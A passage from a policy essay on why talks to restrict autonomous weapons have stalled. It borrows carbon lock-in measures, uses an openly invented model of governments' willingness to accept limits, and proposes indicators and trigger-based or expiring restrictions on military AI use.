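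That consistency favours the view that military usefulness decides the outcome, and it supports Crootof's doubts in 2015 about a ban. The states that make and use the weapons are still the main obstacle. According to Hiebert, a Russian diplomat told a UN meeting in 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Some details fit the usefulness view less well. Belarus is not a leading maker of autonomous weapons and probably voted with its ally Russia. Turkey, which makes the Kargu, backs the American preference for guidelines but was not among the five states that voted no in October. The number of states ready to negotiate also grew by more than half in a year when the weapons were proving effective in Ukraine.

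Supporters of early rules can argue that later negotiators could build on the text's agreed definition or its statement that responsibility stays with people, much as the delegates of 1899 built on the St Petersburg Declaration. Washington and Moscow both had to consent to the text, so neither can easily dismiss it. But the St Petersburg drafters attached their principle to a ban, while the expert group's text contains no ban and mostly restates existing law. The talks have also missed the moment that helped the campaign against blinding lasers, when a battle-ready weapon was about to arrive but hardly anyone had it. If that moment came for AI-guided drones, it was probably around 2020, when the formal talks were four years old and nobody had yet asked the expert group for a draft.

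### Whether the consensus rule is to blame

Many people in Geneva offer a simpler explanation: the CCW's consensus rule kept 98 supporters from starting a negotiation. If they are right, the talks would have stalled however many autonomous weapons were in service, so the stalemate is weak evidence about the effect of integration.

The consensus rule is clearly the best explanation for the events of that Friday night. Under majority voting, the compromise proposal would have passed by Wednesday. The rule also led supporters to keep weakening their own text in the hope of keeping Russia in the talks. Persuading Russia would not have been enough, because the rule lets any objecting state block a proposal, and Events in Focus (2026) names six that have consistently blocked negotiations: Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States.

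Over thirteen years, though, the consensus rule explains less of the failure. The same forum produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003 under the same rule, because no government cared enough to stop them. The rule allows one government to block an agreement, but it doesn't explain why that government refused.

The majority also had a way around the veto and has not used it. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that Article 8 of the convention requires a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, currently 65, agree to one. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, though saying so in a joint statement is easier than voting to override the United States. Even a conference might not have produced a treaty, because under Article 8 it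 would adopt new protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention itself, by consensus. Supporters could avoid the problem entirely by negotiating outside the CCW, as they did on landmines.

Some of them hold back because they want the major powers inside any agreement. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it preferred effective rules to binding ones and that every country with the advanced technology had to take part. This is reasonable for Japan, since a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. But it gives the veto back to the states the rules are mainly meant to restrict, whatever voting procedure the forum uses.

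So the consensus rule explains most of the delay in getting any treaty, but little of the delay in restricting the states that build the most capable weapons. Those states could have stayed out of a treaty adopted by majority vote, as they stayed out of the landmine ban. It is hard to tell from these talks how much integration adds to their reluctance, because the United States had settled its position before the AI-guided weapons arrived. The expert group will also decide its recommendation for 2028 by consensus, so any party can again keep the word "protocol" out.

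## Whether the window can be measured in advance

The diplomats who resume talks on autonomous weapons in March 2027 will not know how much longer any government might stay open to a restriction. Even a rough estimate would help them decide whether to settle for a weak text. Climate researchers have a similar problem with power stations and cars, which commit a country to emissions for years after it buys them. These researchers have gone further than anyone else in quantifying this problem.

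### How climate researchers measure lock-in

In 2010 Davis, Caldeira and Matthews estimated the world's committed emissions, meaning the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for its normal lifetime. For a single power station, this is its yearly emissions multiplied by the years it has left. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) gives their world total as 496 billion tonnes, nearly half of it from power stations. Tong, Zhang and colleagues repeated the estimate for equipment in use in 2018 and got 658 billion tonnes (*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, 2019). That was more than the 420–580 billion tonnes the world could still emit with at least an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

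These totals depend heavily on how long the equipment lasts. One estimate for the world's power stations is 98 billion tonnes if each runs for 20 years, 307 billion for 40 years, and 578 billion for 60. Even researchers with good records of the plants could produce totals several times too high or too low, because owners decide when to close a plant and may change their minds.

Erickson (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, measured how hard equipment is to retire early by the carbon price that would make its owner replace it. The owner of a coal plant has already paid to build it, so closing it makes sense only if the full cost of a replacement is lower than the cost of running the old plant, which is mostly fuel. Suppose that, for each megawatt-hour, the coal plant costs $30 to run and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide, while a new wind farm would cost $60 in all. A carbon price of $30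 a tonne would make the two costs equal. Using real costs, Erickson put the price at about $30 a tonne for coal plants and $20 for gas plants, but over $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars.

Equipment can be hard to give up early even if it has a short life. Cars last about 15 years, compared with about 40 for power stations, but a driver who scraps a working car loses an expensive machine and saves fairly little carbon dioxide.

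Erickson also wanted to include the politics and habits that form around a technology, and used market share as a stand-in for them. Coal would supply 44% of electricity in 2030 on the path the world was then following and 23% on a low-carbon path, so its score is 44/23, or 1.9. This measure is crude, and Erickson warns that all the results depend on which two futures the analyst compares.

### What carries over to military AI

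The price of early retirement is the measure that applies best to military AI. For an army, it would be the extra money a headquarters needs to fight as well without a tool as it did with it. The earlier calculation for the hypothetical targeting tool used this measure and also excluded money already spent.

Seto and colleagues divide carbon lock-in into three kinds that also fit an army well. Infrastructural lock-in comes from things like pipelines or, for an army, data centres and networks. Institutional lock-in comes from rules and organisations, and is usually deliberate, because those who gain from an arrangement write rules to protect it. Behavioural lock-in comes from habit, such as an officer routinely accepting the software's first suggestion. An analyst who counted only servers and contracts would miss most of the institutional and behavioural lock-in.

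Multiplying a year's use by the years remaining works for a coal plant, which burns coal until somebody closes it, but not for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) makes the optimistic case that companies can leave an AI provider fairly cheaply, since several offer similar models and the company keeps its code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists what may still keep them from leaving: proprietary interfaces, data arranged for one system, changed working methods and the skills staff have acquired. Both works are about changing suppliers, but the changed methods and skills would also make it hard to give up AI altogether.

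Staff turnover may therefore be a better measure of how far the window has closed than the age of the software. If a tenth of an army's analysts leave each year and their replacements learn only the new tool, fewer than half of the analysts will know the old method after seven years, even if those who stay forget nothing.

Climate researchers also have advantages that students of military AI lack. They can add up the emissions from every kind of equipment in tonnes and compare the total with an agreed temperature target. Nobody has a unit for military dependence or an agreed limit on it. A country can replace a coal plant whatever its rivals do, while an army that gives up a weapon loses much more if its rivals keep theirs.

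### An illustration of how consent runs out

A simple model can include the rivals. All its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration, not a forecast. A government accepts a restriction while

cB > V + S(t)

B is what the government gains if its rivals give up the capability, and c is the chance that they comply. V is the usefulness the government itself gives up, and S(t) is the switching cost that has built up by month t. In the earlier example of the targeting tool, a ban cost the army $300 million before the purchase and $1.4 billion just after it, so V was $300 million and S rose to $1.1 billion.

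Suppose B is 100 and c is 0.7, so the government expects to gain 70 from a restriction. If V is 40, the government would accept a switching cost of up to 30. If that cost starts at zero and rises by 1 a month, the window closes after 30 months. If V is 75, the government would refuse even on the first day, so there is no window.

Switching costs probably stop rising at some point, since an army can usually rebuild an old method if it spends enough. In the next table, the assumed costs level off at 50.

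| Usefulness given up (V) | When the government would accept a restriction |
|---|---|
| 10 | At any time |
| 40 | In the first 30 months |
| 60 | In the first 10 months |
| 75 | Never |

Timing matters only when V is between about 20 and 70. Below that range, the government would still accept a restriction after full adoption, as governments eventually did with gas. Above it, starting early doesn't help, which may be why the proposed submarine ban failed in 1899. The adoption view and the usefulness view could then each be right about different weapons.

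A disaster can reopen the window by raising B. Suppose that in month 40, ten months after the window closed, an accident convinces the government that its rivals' systems are more dangerous than it thought, and B rises to 150. The expected gain is now 105, while V and S total 80, so the government would accept. If the fear fades and B returns to 100, the window closes again.

SEI's *Breaking the habit of fossil fueled development* points out that policymakers can take advantage of such shocks, but governments respond differently. Seto and colleagues describe how France responded to the oil embargoes of the 1970s by investing heavily in nuclear power, whose share of French electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. In Britain the share rose only from 12% to 19%. After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command gave AI more work, which also raises V in the model.

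Better verification lengthens the window by raising c. When V is 40, raising c from 0.7 to 0.8 adds ten months, as much as making the weapon a quarter less useful would.

The model treats each government separately, but a treaty needs several to agree at once. If a second government with a veto has a V of 65 and all other numbers are the same, its window, and therefore the treaty's, lasts five months. The model also holds V and c constant, but a tool becomes more useful as an army reorganises around it, and inspections become harder to accept as the software spreads.

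### Attempts to measure dependence on AI

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no published measure of how much any armed force depends on AI. One difficulty is that researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to machines, in military systems. It suggests that studies over time might then detect the loss before it does serious harm.

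The most ambitious civilian attempt is a model of lost skills by Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They describe human skill, H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of work people hand to AI, D, on the same scale. Skill changes over time at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part describes learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant ε lets a complete beginner learn, though slowly. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as people hand over more work. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting. In a second equation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are and when others are doing the same.

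In simulations, people's skill falls sharply once AI reaches about 85% of expert level. At 95%, people keep less than 5% of full skill and recover extremely slowly because they have so little left to build on. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI leaves them with 92% more skill than in the baseline.

I would not base a policy on the 85% threshold. Park and colleagues measure AI by its scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law, and in their table GPT-4 had passed the threshold by March 2023. Other assumptions they tried put the threshold as high as 92%, which no model in the table reached until May 2024. A defence ministry could learn little about its own analysts from either date.

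Their estimates of forgetting also vary widely. If people hand over all of a task, their skill halves in about 35 weeks at the rate fitted to doctors who look for bowel growths, but in about 29 years at the rate fitted to airline pilots. Each rate rests on a single measurement, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the medical one. Nineteen experienced doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. But the patients differed between the two periods, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

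*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) suggests measuring retraining costs, how easily prompts and models can move between providers, and how often customers switch. These would show how dependent a buyer is on its supplier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies real conversations with Claude by how much the user relies on it, from people for whom it is one tool among many to people who have difficulty functioning without it. A researcher could apply a similar scale to a headquarters, but would need access to its staff and records.

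Some work is only theoretical. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) modifies Arthur's equation so that the quality of results falls as more people delegate to AI and errors go unnoticed. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, argue from scenarios that dependence on AI is already emerging in individuals, societies and countries.

Governments worry more about depending on foreign suppliers than about depending on AI itself, and the data on foreign dependence are better. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to increase national self-reliance in AI, up from one project in January 2023. *Sovereign AI* (2025) proposes a national index that combines control over data, computing power and models with other factors. A country could score well on such an index and still be unable to manage without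 AI. The self-reliance projects may also make restrictions harder by giving more governments an AI industry to protect.

### What could be tracked now

Without a single measure, a government or a campaign group could still follow several signs for one capability, such as software that proposes targets.

| Indicator | What to record | Public data in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget status | Whether the tool has a permanent budget line | Fairly good for the United States |
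| Doctrine | How many manuals mention the tool, and how many assume it | Many American manuals are public, but someone has to count |
| Training | Share of units trained with the tool, and share still trained without it | Mostly numbers of users |
| Time to revert | Days a headquarters needs to regain its pace with the tool switched off | Only indirect evidence, such as staffing comparisons from exercises |
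| Suppliers | How many companies can provide the capability | Good for the United States |
| Rivals' adoption | The same figures for likely enemies | Thin, especially for China |

Time to revert is the most useful measure because it comes closest to the switching cost itself. It is also the hardest to find, since an army that published it would show enemies how long a cyberattack could hamper it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that countries regularly test moving security-critical work from commercial models to open ones they host themselves. Such a test would show how long it takes to change suppliers, as the Pentagon's seven-month phase-out of Claude did unintentionally. To measure how long it takes to adjust to losing the capability, the army would have to switch off the replacement too.

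Even budget status is less clear than it looks. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* dates the Maven Smart System's permanent budget status to 2023, when only the imagery agency's part of Maven had it. An analyst who relied on that date would misjudge the pace of adoption by more than two years. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds significant growth in federal AI contracts, but contract values don't show what it would cost to leave those contracts. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials described AI-related costs as hard to understand.

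The closest public data on doctrine may be an online map from the advocacy group ARI. MacKenzie's *Interactive map explores policy alignment between allies, adversaries* describes it as a comparison of military AI policies in 45 countries, updated quarterly. Policies on ethics and procurement are easier to collect than doctrine manuals, but they show less about how an army fights.

Data on staff training in AI are weak even inside governments. An older GAO report, summarised by FEDweek, found that the Pentagon had not assigned anyone to define and identify its AI workforce. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. Attendance figures for those courses would show how many staff can use AI, but the share who can still work without it matters more to whether a restriction is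 feasible.

Suppliers are easy to count, but the number is easy to misinterpret. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Some of them, such as Nvidia and Oracle, are better known for chips or data centres than for models. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude.

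Figures on rivals are the weakest. The *Global Military AI Tracker* covers many countries' strategies and deals but leaves out the United States and China. NSPM-11 tells American intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, so the US government may know much more about China than the public does. Comparisons would be difficult even with better data. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, point out that services, agencies and countries have no common vocabulary for military AI. Two armies could therefore use the same software while only one counts it as military AI.

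Congress could collect some of this information with little effort. The Senate bill that Vincent describes would make companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more report on their security, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have to disclose stolen models and worrying AI behaviour, but not how much the armed forces rely on the product. If the Pentagon had a similar duty to report the time to revert, in secret if necessary, legislators would learn more about the window than they could from any user count.

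### Limits that respond to events

A legislature could use these indicators to set a limit now, for instance that no more than a third of brigades may use a targeting tool until a treaty is in place, but it would probably choose the wrong number. In the model with V at 40, suppose, generously, that analysts know c to within 0.1, V to within 5, and the monthly rise in switching costs to within a factor of two. The window could still close after anything from seven and a half months to seven and a half years.

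Switching costs may not rise steadily either. If they start at 1 and double every seven months, roughly as Maven's user numbers have, they reach 8 after 21 months. An analyst who projected the average rise so far would expect them to take another 66 months to reach 30, but with continued doubling they would take only 13. History doesn't help much to correct such errors, because weapons that states never restricted have no end date to learn from. Officials would also adapt to the limit. If a permanent budget line set off a review, a programme office could avoid it by keeping its tool on short contracts.

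A trigger-based restriction needs no forecast, because governments or legislators agree on it early but it takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require the artillery headquarters to switch off its targeting tool once a year while inspectors time how long it takes to return to its old pace of finding targets. If that takes more than a week, the army has to stop issuing the tool to new units until the time falls to a week or less. The one-week threshold is as arbitrary as a threshold of a third of brigades, but legislators can adjust it after each exercise, whereas they may discover that a forecast was wrong only after the window has closed.

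The exercise would also slow the process it measures, because staff would practise the older method. In the model, if practice kept the switching cost from ever passing 25, a government with a V of 40 would stay willing indefinitely. Park and colleagues' result on mandatory practice is consistent with this, though it comes from a simulation. However, the army runs the exercise and could distort the result by preparing one headquarters especially well, so inspectors would have to choose the unit and the date.

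Triggers are harder to design between rivals, because all of them have to be able to see the triggering event. They could promise not to field a weapon until somebody else does, but each would have to trust the others about software it can't inspect. A treaty can also be written to take effect only after particular countries join, which protects those that sign early. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect, because some of them haven't ratified it.

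An expiring restriction lasts for a fixed period unless governments renew it. Governments that are unsure how useful a weapon will become may accept such a restriction when they would refuse a permanent ban. But they may later refuse to renew it, as several major powers did with the balloon declaration of 1899. In the model, supporters must win consent again when the restriction expires, after V and S have both had time to rise.

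Legislators could avoid this by making the permission expire and leaving the restriction permanent. For example, the army's right to use a targeting tool could expire every two years unless the legislature voted to renew it. Opponents would no longer need a majority to stop it. Renewal could still become routine, since the army's case for keeping the tool would be stronger each time.

NSPM-11 already uses time limits, though for a different purpose. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on. An agency head can make an exception for at most a year and must report it in writing to the president's advisers within 30 days. Congress could put the same conditions on a capability and require each request to include the results of an exercise without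 AI. The memorandum also orders an update and yearly review of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but officials can use a review to loosen a rule as easily as to tighten it. A time limit would be safer in a statute than in a memorandum, since NSPM-11 itself cancelled President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, issued less than two years earlier.
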